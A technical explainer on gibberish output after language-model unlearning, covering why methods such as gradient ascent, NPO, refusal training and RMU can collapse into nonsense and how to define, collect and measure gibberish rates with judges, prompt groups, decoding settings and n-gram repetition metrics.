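# Measuring gibberish output after language model unlearning

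## What unlearning does and why it can produce nonsense

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned some chosen material. For a large language model, which predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, the material might be a private person's details, a copyrighted novel or advice on making a virus more dangerous. These models can memorize parts of their training text and repeat them on request. Laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to demand that their data be erased.

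The cleanest way to comply with a removal request is to delete the material and train the model again from the start. Few developers could afford to do that for every request. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of training GPT-4 at more than $100 million. Unlearning methods instead adjust the finished model's weights with a short run of further training. As a side effect of several of these methods, the model answers questions about the removed material with one word repeated over and over, broken fragments, or blank space. The formulas that these methods optimize explain much of this behavior.

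### The retrained model and the TOFU benchmark

*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) divides the dataset a model has learned from into a forget set, whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, which is everything else. By this definition, unlearning succeeds to the extent that the adjusted model behaves like the retrained model, which is what a developer would get by training on the retain set alone.

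Under this definition nonsense is a failure, even though it reveals none of the removed information, because a retrained model asked about an unfamiliar person will usually make up an answer in ordinary English. Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024), in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, give two practical reasons why this matters. A language model should be able to give a plausible reply about names it has never encountered, so producing gibberish makes it less useful. Gibberish may also leak private information, because if a model breaks down only on certain names, an outsider can tell which names someone asked to remove.

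Much of the research uses TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, which *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes as the field's de facto testbed. For *TOFU* (2024), Maini, Feng and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors, 4,000 pairs in all. Researchers first fine-tune a model on all the pairs, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the set). Because the authors are invented, the model can only have learned about them from the fine-tuning data. Producing a real retrained model also takes little compute, since it requires only one more fine-tuning run without the forget set.

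A common score on TOFU is ROUGE-L recall. It is the length of the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the model's response and the reference answer, gaps allowed, divided by the length of the reference. A perfect copy scores 1. In experiments by Lu and colleagues with Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter open model, the fine-tuned model scored 0.908 on the forget questions and the retrained model scored 0.381. The retrained model's score is well above zero, probably because a wrong answer still reuses much of the question's wording. A method that lowers the score to zero has therefore gone further than retraining would, and the score alone does not distinguish refusals from gibberish.

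### Gradient ascent and gradient difference

Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the answer $y$ after the prompt $x$. Ordinary training lowers the prediction loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which makes the training answers more likely. Gradient ascent (GA) runs this backwards on the forget set. Put as a loss to minimize, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

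On a forget prompt, this loss decreases as the probability of the forgotten answer falls. Since probabilities must sum to one, the lost probability moves to other token sequences, but the loss does not depend on which ones. It is the same whether the probability moves to a fluent wrong answer or a row of commas.

Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point. The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so the optimizer can always lower the loss further. In a softmax classifier (the kind of output layer that language models use), the push on the score of the unwanted label is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the label's current probability. This factor is 0.01 at $p = 0.99$ and rises to 0.99 at $p = 0.01$, when the model has almost stopped choosing the label. Ordinary training has the same factor, but there it shrinks as the model learns the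 right answer. Under gradient ascent it grows as the model forgets, so the push is strongest when there is nothing left to forget. Because all prompts share the same weights, these updates also damage the model's responses to other prompts.

Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse. When they ran gradient ascent on TOFU's 5% task, the model's performance on other questions quickly fell to zero. Its resemblance to the retrained model briefly improved, then fell too, and its outputs turned to gibberish after it had drifted far from its starting point. One could try to stop early, but they found no pattern across tasks that a practitioner could use to decide when. On the 1% task, the best moment came at the sixth gradient step.

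This behaviour was known before TOFU existed. In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) fine-tuned a small open model, OPT-1.3B, on the first Harry Potter novel, then applied gradient ascent to part of the book, with an added term to preserve the model's behaviour on other text. When given a passage from the novel to continue, the unlearned model wrote "Harry Harry Harry" until the output ended. It did the same with passages from the book that had been left out of the unlearning, but still wrote readable sentences when prompted with other fiction. The repeated word must be among the most common in the text the model was supposed to forget, which suggests that the loss has little control over what replaces the original answer.

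Yao and colleagues did not regard nonsensical output as a defect. They wanted outputs to differ as much as possible from the unwanted text, rather than to resemble those of a retrained model. They argued that nonsense is the best a developer can expect with only examples of what to avoid, and that a simple check could replace it with a stock refusal. However, in their experiments on harmful questions, a model trained with plain gradient ascent still gave harmful answers after about 200 batches, even though the loss on the harmful examples had risen above 60. After about 1,000 batches, it had stopped giving harmful answers but was also producing nonsense on harmless questions.

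Gradient difference (GradDiff, or GDiff) tries to contain the damage by adding ordinary training on the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GradDiff}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} + w_r\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The weight $w_r$ scales the second term. Maini and colleagues set it to 1 and drew one random retain example for each forget example. The second term helps on the prompts it covers. In Lu and colleagues' Llama-2-7B runs, ROUGE-L recall on the retain set was 0.001 after gradient ascent and 0.601 after gradient difference.

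The retain term does not change the reward on a forget prompt, though. It can help there only indirectly, by keeping the shared weights able to produce sentences, and this is often not enough. Maini and colleagues saw gibberish after two passes over the forget set, even from methods that used retain data. It appeared in answers to questions about real authors and world facts as well as to the forget questions. One example comes from a method that resembles gradient difference but penalizes drift from the original model's predictions on the retain set. Its answer about an invented author's next project begins as a normal sentence and then repeats the word "running".

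### Negative preference optimization

Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a repair of the missing lower bound. Zhang and colleagues derived it from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for training a model on pairs of responses in which one is better than the other. In unlearning there is a response to avoid and no better one to set against it, so they dropped the better response from the formula. What remains is

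$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right],$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before unlearning and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The fraction compares the forgotten answer's present probability with its original one. As it goes to zero, the loss goes to zero as well and can fall no further.

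The gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight,

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta} + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\beta}}.$$

At the start the two probabilities are equal, so $W$ is 1 and NPO takes the same steps as gradient ascent. As the answer becomes less likely, $W$ shrinks and training slows, sooner when $\beta$ is larger. When the answer is 100 times less likely than at the start, $W$ is about 0.02 with $\beta = 1$ but about 0.77 with $\beta = 0.1$. With $\beta = 0.1$, $W$ reaches 0.02 only when the answer is $10^{20}$ times less likely, which for a 60-token answer means that the probability of each token has roughly halved. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the slowing disappears and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

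Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simple logistic regression with nearly unrelated examples, gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them only in proportion to the logarithm of that number. Language models are very different from that setting, but the TOFU runs agreed with the theory: NPO's scores levelled off where those of gradient ascent crashed. NPO's slower movement may also mean weaker removal. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) compared the two losses by the size of their effect on the targeted data and found that gradient ascent had the larger effect, and so the stronger removal by that measure.

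NPO does not specify what the model should answer instead. Researchers usually add the same retain term as in gradient difference, and Zhang and colleagues showed sampled responses from this version that were fluent but wrong, much like those of a retrained model. They conjectured that the retain term preserves sentence templates while the NPO term removes the facts. Mekala and colleagues examined NPO's answers on the same benchmark more closely and found that they were often nonsensical or contradicted the question by changing a name. They attribute this to the forget prompts getting only negative feedback. The two accounts do not really conflict, because a model can produce a few good samples and still have a high rate of bad ones. NPO slows unlearning down, which makes collapse less likely but still possible.

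### Why low likelihood favours "keen keen keen"

Lu and colleagues use one TOFU question to illustrate the underlying problem. The question asks which book by the invented author Edward Patrick Sullivan most clearly shows the influence of his father's work as a radiologist. They collected one answer each from the original fine-tuned model, the retrained model and a collapsed model, and calculated how likely each answer is. The last column gives the average probability per token, calculated from the log likelihood.

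| Source of the answer | Answer | Log likelihood | Average probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Names the correct book, *Nell: A Tale of Emerald Isle* | -0.0074 | 99.3% |
| Retrained model | Names a made-up book, *The X-Ray of Shadows* | -0.9984 | 36.8% |
| Collapsed model | "keen keen keen", and so on | -1.5005 | 22.3% |

(The log likelihoods must be averages per token. As totals they would give the first two answers probabilities of 99% and 37%, and one model cannot assign both to different answers to the same question.)

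Unlearning ought to produce the retrained model's answer, which is fluent, responsive and wrong. But minimizing log likelihood favors the gibberish, which has the lowest value of the three answers at -1.5005, compared with -0.9984 for the retrained model's answer.

All three figures in the table are likelihoods under the original model, whichever model wrote the answer. They show that an answer's distance from what the original model would have written is a poor guide to good unlearning. They don't show how gradient ascent arrives at "keen", because gradient ascent calculates the probability of one fixed text, the answer to be forgotten, under a model that changes at every step.

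Lu and colleagues also found that the probability the retrained model gives to the true answers in the forget set varies widely between questions. Some of these answers are easy to guess from the retain set and from general knowledge of what such answers look like. The right target probability therefore differs for each question and is often well above the minimum. A loss that rewards the lowest possible probability for every true answer will push those probabilities too low, and a model that can no longer produce coherent language can score better on it than the retrained model. In their view, NPO has the same problem because its loss, although bounded, still pushes the model towards unlikely text.

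Their own method replaces likelihood with a classifier's estimate of whether a response draws on the forget set. The classifier gave 0.9998 to the original answer, 0.2824 to the gibberish and 0.0061 to the retrained model's answer, so the desired answer scored lowest in this example.

### Training towards a refusal

The more obvious way to fill the gap is to tell the model what to answer. Refusal-based methods pair each forget question with a sentence such as "I don't know". Maini and colleagues wrote 100 variants of the refusal and trained on them in the ordinary way, alongside the retain set:

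$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IDK}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{idk}} \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

Refusal training teaches the model to answer a forget prompt with a specific, readable sentence. The loss cannot go below zero, and its gradient shrinks as the model learns to refuse. The loss makes the forgotten answer less likely only indirectly, by making the refusal more likely.

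Later papers often use the label IDK for a different loss. Maini and colleagues had also tried the original DPO objective, found it unstable and settled on the formula above. Both Lu and colleagues and Mekala and colleagues nevertheless describe the "I don't know" baseline as a form of DPO, and the latter call it IdkPO. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IdkPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{idk}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{idk}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_f \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_f \mid x)}\right)\right] + w_r\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

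where $y_f$ is the forgotten answer and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. Anyone comparing published results for "IDK" needs to check which of the two losses produced them, because they do not reward quite the same thing.

The DPO version rewards the model for increasing the probability of the refusal relative to that of the forgotten answer, compared with where both started. The loss can fall even if the refusal becomes less likely. For example, if the refusal becomes 10 times less likely and the forgotten answer 1,000 times less likely, the loss falls, but the model has shifted probability from both to other text that the loss does not specify. A method that specifies a replacement can therefore still produce nonsense. Mekala and colleagues did find incoherent answers from IdkPO. They attributed them to the refusal, which is the same for every prompt and so unlike the model's usual answers that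 learning it requires drastic changes to the weights. Their alternative keeps the DPO loss but replaces the refusal with invented answers that fit the question, such as a different genre for a novelist's books.

A model that learns to refuse cleanly avoids gibberish, but it still differs from a model retrained without the removed data. Zhang and colleagues report that both kinds of refusal training also tend to make the model answer "I don't know" to commonsense questions. Lu and colleagues add that anyone who asks can learn from a refusal whose data the developer has removed. Others raise much the same privacy complaint about nonsense output.

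### Steering internal representations

One further method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), reaches nonsense by another route. It does not train on the probability of any answer. It works on the hidden state, the vector of numbers that a layer in the middle of the network passes on to the next layer. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, give its loss as

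$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\big\|h_\theta(x) - c\,u\big\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\big\|h_\theta(x) - h_{\text{ref}}(x)\big\|^2.$$

Here $h_\theta(x)$ is the hidden state at the chosen layer, $u$ is a random direction fixed before training, and $c$ sets how far to push along that direction. The first term moves the hidden states of all forget texts towards the same arbitrary point. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, keeps the hidden states of retain texts close to those of the original model.

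If the first term works perfectly, the later layers receive nearly the same vector, with a little noise, for every token of a forget prompt. The vectors then no longer carry information about which question was asked or which words came before. Dang and colleagues show that under this assumption, and with a linear approximation of the later layers, the model's scores for the next token follow a normal distribution around a value that does not depend on the prompt. Such scores are a poor basis for fluent writing, in which each word must fit the ones before it.

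Dang and colleagues tested the idea on Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, with 3,260 questions on biology and cybersecurity from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. For each of 30 generated tokens, they recorded the highest score that any word in the vocabulary received, as a measure of the model's confidence. After RMU, these maximum scores bunched together and their peak moved lower, as the theory predicts. This is good evidence that RMU lowers confidence, but weaker evidence that it causes gibberish, since an unsure model can also write a readable sentence that is false. Dang and colleagues claim only that the responses become wrong or nonsensical, and we can't tell from the mechanism which a given prompt will produce.

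## Deciding what counts as gibberish and which responses to collect

The formulas explain why unlearning can produce nonsense, but they don't predict how often it will. To find out, an evaluator has to question the unlearned model and count the gibberish answers. The count depends on how the evaluator separates gibberish from merely poor answers and on which answers they collect. Evaluators make these choices differently and often report little about them, so two published rates may not measure the same thing.

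### Four kinds of gibberish

Lu and colleagues describe a typical gibberish answer from each of four unlearning methods and label its kind:

- **Repeated tokens**, from gradient ascent. The "keen keen keen" answer is of this kind.
- **Fragments**, from SCRUB, a method that pushes the model's predictions away from the original model's on the forget set and holds them close on the retain set. The answer is a string of stray letters and punctuation, such as "Sin to,.-inA D R R."
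- **Repeated sentences**, from NPO. An answer about civil engineering opens normally and then goes round and round on "Moreover. It instilled a sense of discipline."
- **Repeated phrases**, from DareU, the classifier-based method that Lu and colleagues propose. The answer lists geology books by an invented author, including "Street Geology", "Stuck in KarAChi Karst" and "Still KarAChi Karst".

The repeated tokens and the fragments are clearly gibberish. The repeated sentences are a little harder to classify, because each one is nearly grammatical and only the repetition is senseless. The book list is harder still, because it is a complete sentence with six different titles. Four of them mention Karachi's karst (a kind of limestone landscape) and some capital letters are in odd places, but a reader can follow the sentence easily.

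This list is a fluent answer with some clumsy repetition, and it is probably false. It is not gibberish if gibberish means text that a reader cannot follow as language. Lu and colleagues count it as gibberish, so by that standard their gibberish rate for DareU may be somewhat high, which would make their own method look worse than it is.

### Two definitions from one benchmark

In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) introduced SUITE, a benchmark for removing what a model knows about four real subjects: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship. They wrote two definitions of gibberish, one for the language model that judged the responses and one for the people who checked a sample of its verdicts.

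The judge had to answer YES if a response contained any gibberish, "regardless of whether it also contains valid information", and NO only if the response was coherent throughout. The prompt's examples of gibberish include garbled characters, repetitive loops, word salad (real words in a meaningless order), confused mixtures of languages, correct content surrounded by incoherent fragments, and responses that "trail off into nonsense after a coherent start".

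Human raters were told to answer Yes if the text was "impossible to follow as language" and No if it was readable and made sense. A correct answer could still count as gibberish if the writing made it very hard to understand. Raters were also told to ignore capitalization, so "KarAChi" should not be marked as gibberish for its capitals alone.

Both definitions exclude refusals and wrong answers. For example, after one run of unlearning, an NPO model wrote that the space shuttle Challenger took its name from a British children's novel by Jules Verne. This answer is absurd but readable. A measure that counted it as gibberish would confuse gibberish with hallucination, and would penalize an unlearned model for the kind of wrong answer a retrained model gives when it guesses.

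The definitions give different results for answers that are only partly broken. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked several models which blood cells carry oxygen, after a preface that mentioned biosecurity. Their unlearning method, RA², steers a model's hidden states for forget texts towards those of nearby retain texts. The RA² model correctly named red blood cells, then added that they "containtain hemoglobin, a proteintein that binds to oxygen". This answer should count as gibberish under the judge's definition, because it has garbled words and is not coherent throughout, but not under the raters' definition, because anyone can follow it.

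The table applies both definitions to this answer and to other hard cases. The verdicts are interpretations of the definitions' wording, and a real judge or rater might decide differently.

| Response | Judge's definition | Raters' definition |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal, such as "I am unable to verify this information" | No | No |
| The false story about the Jules Verne novel | No | No |
| A clear sentence with one name altered | No | No |
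| The list of geology books | Probably no | No |
| "NoNoNoNo", from a model trained to answer "No idea" | Yes | Yes |
| The correct answer with "containtain" and "proteintein" | Yes | No |
| "Pad 14 14 15 16 17 18 19 20", when asked for a launch pad | Yes | Unclear |
| The looping sentence about discipline | Yes | Unclear |
| An empty answer | No rule | No rule |

The unclear cases arise because the raters' instructions don't cover responses that can be followed but don't make sense, such as a launch pad number that turns into counting. The difference in wording mattered little for SUITE, where the judge and the raters disagreed on only 4 of 278 responses, presumably because most were plainly readable or plainly broken. It could matter much more for a method that mostly produces small slips like "containtain".

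Evaluators can avoid choosing between the definitions by using three labels: readable throughout, partly broken, and unreadable. The share of unreadable answers is the gibberish rate under the raters' definition. Adding the share of partly broken answers gives roughly the rate under the judge's definition.

Empty answers need their own rule. Neither SUITE definition mentions them, although the separate prompt that Peleg and colleagues use to test retained knowledge counts an empty response as a failure. Ling and colleagues count an output as degenerate if it is empty, extremely short or highly repetitive. A model that left every answer blank would therefore be 100% degenerate on their measure, while its score with the SUITE judge would depend on how that judge treated an empty string. It seems best to report the share of empty answers separately, because a blank contains no text that a reader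 could follow or fail to follow. Very short answers are not a problem in themselves, because the right answer to many SUITE questions is a single word. When asked for an antonym of "Challenger", one model answered "The", which is a failure because the answer is incomplete, not because it is short.

The degenerate rate also misses word salad that is neither short nor repetitive. On general-knowledge questions preceded by a hazardous-biology or cybersecurity example, Ling and colleagues report a degenerate rate of 1.8% for RMU-LAT, a variant of RMU with adversarial training. Yet its ROUGE-L score was 5.48 out of 100, compared with 27.91 for the original model. Some of that drop may come from fluent wrong answers, but the degenerate rate counts only blanks and repetition, so it cannot rule out other kinds of nonsense.

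Another approach is to grade responses instead of counting them. *Visual-Guided Key-Token Regularization for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) uses a classifier with four classes: noise, word salad, mild gibberish and clean. Its "GIB" score is the average probability that the classifier gives to "clean", so a higher score means less gibberish. The average keeps some information about borderline answers, but it is not a gibberish rate. A score of 80% could come from 80 answers given a 100% probability of being clean and 20 given 0%, or from 100 answers given 80% each.

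### Choosing the prompts

Most gibberish rates come from forget prompts, where collapse is most likely. Lu and colleagues calculated theirs over all the forget questions, and Peleg and colleagues also used only questions about the forgotten subject. Such a rate measures how the model handles the removed material, but not whether the damage extends to other topics.

*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) reports that after gradient ascent, a model wrote "always always always" when asked about an author it was meant to forget, and also when asked about authors it should have remembered, real authors and facts about the world. Its scores on the standard TOFU measures all fell to their minimum, which could pass for successful forgetting if one looked only at the forget set. A gibberish rate from forget prompts alone would not distinguish this model from one that broke down only on those prompts,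 because both would score 100%.

An evaluator therefore needs several groups of prompts, with a separate rate for each:

- **Forget prompts** in the wording used for unlearning.
- **Paraphrases** and indirect questions about the same facts.
- **Neighbouring prompts**, which share a word or a context with the forgotten material but ask about something else.
- **Retain prompts**, about material that the model should still know.
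- **Unrelated prompts**, such as general knowledge questions and everyday requests.

Paraphrases matter because a model may produce gibberish only on the exact wording it saw during unlearning. For each subject in SUITE, Peleg and colleagues took 25 facts and asked for each one directly, in reverse (giving the fact and asking for the event) and indirectly, without naming the event. They produced 15 variants of every question, using one language model to write the variants for training and another to write those for evaluation, so that a shared writing style would not make the test too easy. They also asked the questions both with and without a few retain questions in front. Their gibberish rate is an average over all these versions, but their score for remaining knowledge takes the worst case, so a fact counts as remembered if any version of the question elicits it. A worst-case gibberish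 rate would be higher, perhaps much higher, than the average, and readers could easily confuse the two.

Neighbouring prompts can reveal failures that forget prompts and unrelated prompts both miss. Peleg and colleagues unlearned the Challenger disaster using a simplified training set with no harmless uses of the word "Challenger". They then asked ten questions that contained the word but were unrelated to the disaster, such as questions about the Dodge muscle car or the letters in the word itself. The RMU model produced gibberish for all ten. When they wrote "challenger" with a lowercase c, it gave plausible but often wrong answers. The capitalized word, rather than the subject, seems to have triggered the gibberish.

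Ling and colleagues saw a similar effect from context. When they asked which pigment makes plants green, the RMU model answered chlorophyll. When they put a preface about a biosecurity review before the same question, it wrote "This is a saaaa". The gradient ascent model failed with and without the preface.

Retain prompts test nearby knowledge, and unrelated prompts test whether the model still works at all. Ideally, according to *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), an unlearned model behaves like the original on everything outside the forget set. The paper checks the unlearned model's answers for repetition and compares their quality with the original model's. The main quality comparison uses 300 open-ended requests from AlpacaEval, a collection of user instructions. Open-ended requests are useful because they call for long answers, which give a model more chances to become incoherent. The paper's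 main tests of retained knowledge use 100 questions in seven wordings each, for 700 responses.

Pooling the groups would hide most of the difference between them. If a model gives gibberish on 90 of 100 forget prompts and 5 of 500 unrelated ones, the pooled rate is 16%, while the separate rates are 90% and 1%.

### Greedy and sampled decoding

A decoding rule turns the model's next-token probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Apart from small numerical effects, it gives the same answer every time, so results are easy to reproduce. However, it tends to loop. Once a phrase has appeared a few times, models often give it an even higher probability of appearing again, and greedy decoding never picks a less probable token that could break the repetition.

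Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called the temperature, $T$, controls how adventurous the draw is:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $z_i$ is the model's score for token $i$. If one token scores 3 points above another, it is about 20 times as likely at $T = 1$ and about 400 times as likely at $T = 0.5$. A higher temperature can break a loop, but it also lets in more unlikely tokens, so the same damaged model might produce repeated words under greedy decoding and fragments under sampling. Neither rule is the correct one. Greedy decoding suits comparisons between papers, while sampling at the settings that users will have gives a better idea of what they will see.

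Ling and colleagues used greedy decoding. Lu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.8 while training DareU, but they don't give the decoding rule, length limit or detector behind their reported gibberish rates. Evaluators who sample should also state how many answers they drew for each prompt. They should mention any repetition penalty because it lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, which can suppress the loops they are trying to count.

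### Maximum length and stop tokens

The evaluator also caps the number of new tokens. Ling and colleagues allowed 32. Peleg and colleagues allowed 50 when measuring the gibberish rate, because the correct answers are one to four words long. They allowed 1,000 when testing for repetition on AlpacaEval.

A short cap on response length can hide repetition, as one of SUITE's sample answers shows. Asked which company makes the Dodge Challenger, an NPO model named Chevrolet, wrote "but actually the correct answer is", and started the whole sentence again, this time with Pontiac. Each pass takes a little over 20 tokens. A 32-token cap would cut the answer off partway through the second pass, where it still looks like a correction. By 50 tokens the model has begun a third pass, so an attentive reader will suspect a loop. If the model continued to 1,000 tokens, it would get through more than 40 passes,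 and the loop would be obvious.

Capping responses at 32 or 50 tokens would miss a loop that starts later. If a model writes 60 good tokens and then repeats a ten-token sentence, the response shows no problem at either cap, but at 1,000 tokens it contains 94 copies of that sentence.

The SUITE results for Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, are consistent with this. After unlearning all four subjects in turn, NPO had the lowest gibberish rate of the four existing methods compared, 25.3% against 84.1% for gradient difference. But its 1,000-token AlpacaEval answers were the most repetitive. They scored 600 for variety, based on how evenly two- and three-word sequences are spread, compared with 722 for gradient difference and 752 for the original model. Length may not fully explain this, because the prompts also differed, and NPO was not the most repetitive method on Ministral-3-3B, the other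 model in the comparison.

An evaluator can separate the two effects by generating each answer once, with a cap of 1,000 tokens, and applying the detector to the first 32 tokens, the first 50 and the full text. The model and prompt are the same in all three cases, so any increase in detected gibberish must come from later in the answer.

The effect of response length also depends on the definition of gibberish. SUITE's judge definition counts a whole response as gibberish if it contains a single broken spot. If every token had an independent 0.1% chance of starting such a spot, 3% of 32-token answers, 5% of 50-token answers and 63% of 1,000-token answers would contain one, even though the model would be equally damaged in each case. Length matters less under a definition that requires the text as a whole to be unreadable.

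A cap also cuts off fluent answers. Several fluent SUITE samples end mid-sentence because they reached 50 tokens, and a judge who doesn't know about the cap may mistake this for a failure. The problem would be worse with the paper abstracts that Lu and colleagues use as a second dataset, which average 223 tokens. Evaluators should record whether each answer ended on its own or at the cap, and tell the judge not to penalize answers for being cut off.

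A model ends its answer by producing a stop token, a special marker for the end of a turn. Chat models use different markers, and if the software doesn't recognize the right one, even a good model may answer the question and then continue with invented questions or repetition until it reaches the length cap. Some unlearning methods instead train the model to end its answer immediately, which leaves an empty response.

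### Running the original and retrained models

Many of these problems have nothing to do with unlearning. A wrong stop token, a badly formatted prompt or an oversensitive detector will raise any model's measured gibberish rate. Running the original model through the same pipeline, with the same prompts, decoding, cap and detector, helps catch them. In SUITE, the original Llama and Ministral models had gibberish rates of 0.4% and 0.2% on the forget questions. A rate of 1% after unlearning would therefore mean little, but a rate of 25% would clearly come from the unlearning. If the original model had scored 10%, the pipeline would be the first thing to check.

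The retrained model shows how much gibberish to expect from a model that has never seen the material. The original model can't show this because it was trained on the answers to the forget questions. Lu and colleagues ran both on TOFU and found no gibberish from either, so in that setting a lack of training on the material does not by itself make a model incoherent, and any gibberish after unlearning is damage.

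No retrained model is available for SUITE, because its facts come from the model's original training. A partial substitute is to ask the original model about things that don't exist, and measure how much of its output is gibberish. This would show how coherent the model is when it doesn't know the answer. Peleg and colleagues asked such questions, including what the currency of "Thalvoria" is, but they did so to find out how each model naturally declines to answer.

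### What a paper should state

For others to be able to reproduce a gibberish rate, a paper needs to give:

- the definition, with its rule for answers that are partly broken, empty or cut off;
- the detector, including its version and its full prompt or threshold;
- the groups of prompts, the number in each, and who or what wrote the paraphrases;
- the prompt format, including any examples or other text placed before the question;
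- the decoding rule, with the temperature, the number of answers per prompt and any repetition penalty if these apply;
- the maximum number of new tokens, the stop tokens, and the share of answers that reached the maximum;
- the rate for the original model and, where one exists, the retrained model, from the same pipeline;
- the responses themselves, so that readers who prefer another definition can count again.

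## Flagging gibberish with rules for repetition, length and likelihood

The quickest way to flag gibberish responses is with a rule that calculates a number from the text and compares it with a threshold. A rule needs no human raters, usually runs on thousands of answers in seconds, and gives the same result every time. But each rule detects only one symptom, such as repetition or unlikely wording, so it misses gibberish without that symptom.

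### Counting repeated word sequences

Most repetition rules count n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words or tokens. "Red blood cells carry oxygen" contains four 2-grams (bigrams), three 3-grams (trigrams) and two 4-grams. In general, a text of $T$ words contains $M = T - n + 1$ n-grams. If $c(g)$ is the number of times the n-gram $g$ occurs, two simple measures are

$$\text{distinct}_n = \frac{\text{number of different n-grams}}{M}, \qquad \text{top}_n = \frac{\max_g c(g)}{M}.$$

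The share of distinct n-grams is 1 when no n-gram repeats and falls towards 0 as the text becomes more repetitive. The share of the most frequent n-gram rises with repetition and reaches 1 when the text is a single repeated word.

*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) reports the share of the most frequent 4-gram and a ratio of distinct tokens for answers to 400 TOFU forget questions. The paper's method, CLReg, adds a training term that pushes the hidden states of forget texts away from those of retain texts. As Tang and Khanna strengthened this term, the 4-gram share rose from 0.056 to 0.618.

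Sequences of four words suit this measure because good prose often repeats shorter ones, such as "of the" and "in a". The measure never reaches zero. In a text with no repetition, every 4-gram has a share of $1/M$, so short answers get higher values than long ones. An answer of 21 tokens has 18 sequences of four and scores 1/18, or 0.056, if none of them repeats. The starting value in the CLReg experiment may therefore reflect only the length of the answers.

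The 4-gram share also misses loops with a long period. If a text repeats the same $p$ words, each 4-gram makes up about $1/p$ of it, however many times the words repeat. Each pass of the loop in the NPO answer about the Dodge Challenger was a little over 20 tokens long. If every pass had been identical, the answer's 4-gram share would have settled just below 0.05, which is lower than the starting value for CLReg.

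The share of distinct n-grams handles this case better, because a loop increases the total number of n-grams without adding distinct ones. For a 20-token loop, the share would drop to about 0.02 by the thousandth token. It also falls with length in good text, since any long answer reuses common words and phrases, so evaluators should only compare it between answers of similar length.

A repetition rule can count either words or tokens. If the software splits text at spaces, "NoNoNoNo" is one word and contains no bigrams, so a word-based rule misses the repetition. Counting tokens would probably reveal it. But models split text into tokens differently, so the same answer could get two different scores. Using one tokenizer for every model's answers avoids this.

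### Entropy under misleading names

The two measures above use only the number of different n-grams or the count of the commonest one. Entropy uses all the counts. With $f(g) = c(g)/M$ for the relative frequency of each n-gram,

$$H_n = -\sum_g f(g)\,\log_2 f(g).$$

Entropy is 0 bits when a text repeats a single n-gram, and it reaches its maximum of $\log_2 M$ when all $M$ n-grams are different. A text with entropy $H$ is as varied as one with $2^H$ distinct, equally common n-grams, so 3 bits corresponds to eight of them.

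Unlearning papers often combine the entropies of two- and three-word sequences:

$$S = 100\,(w_2 H_2 + w_3 H_3).$$

The measure comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), a paper on changing individual facts in a model. RWKU, a 2024 benchmark for removing knowledge of famous people, uses it, as do Peleg and colleagues for the AlpacaEval answers in SUITE.

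The factor of 100 follows from the size of the published scores. An answer of 1,000 words has 999 bigrams, so its entropy cannot exceed about 10 bits, yet the original Llama model scored 752 in SUITE, which is consistent with 7.52 bits multiplied by 100. The weights are harder to recover from published scores. The usual implementation probably sets $w_2 = 1/3$ and $w_3 = 2/3$, counting trigrams twice as heavily as bigrams. The two entropies tend to be close, so the weights seldom matter much, but a paper that reports the measure should state them.

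The names that papers give this score cause more confusion. Peleg and colleagues call it a measure of repetitiveness and shorten it to "Rep." in their results, although a higher value means less repetition. A reader who took the label literally would wrongly conclude that the original Llama model repeats itself more than the unlearned ones.

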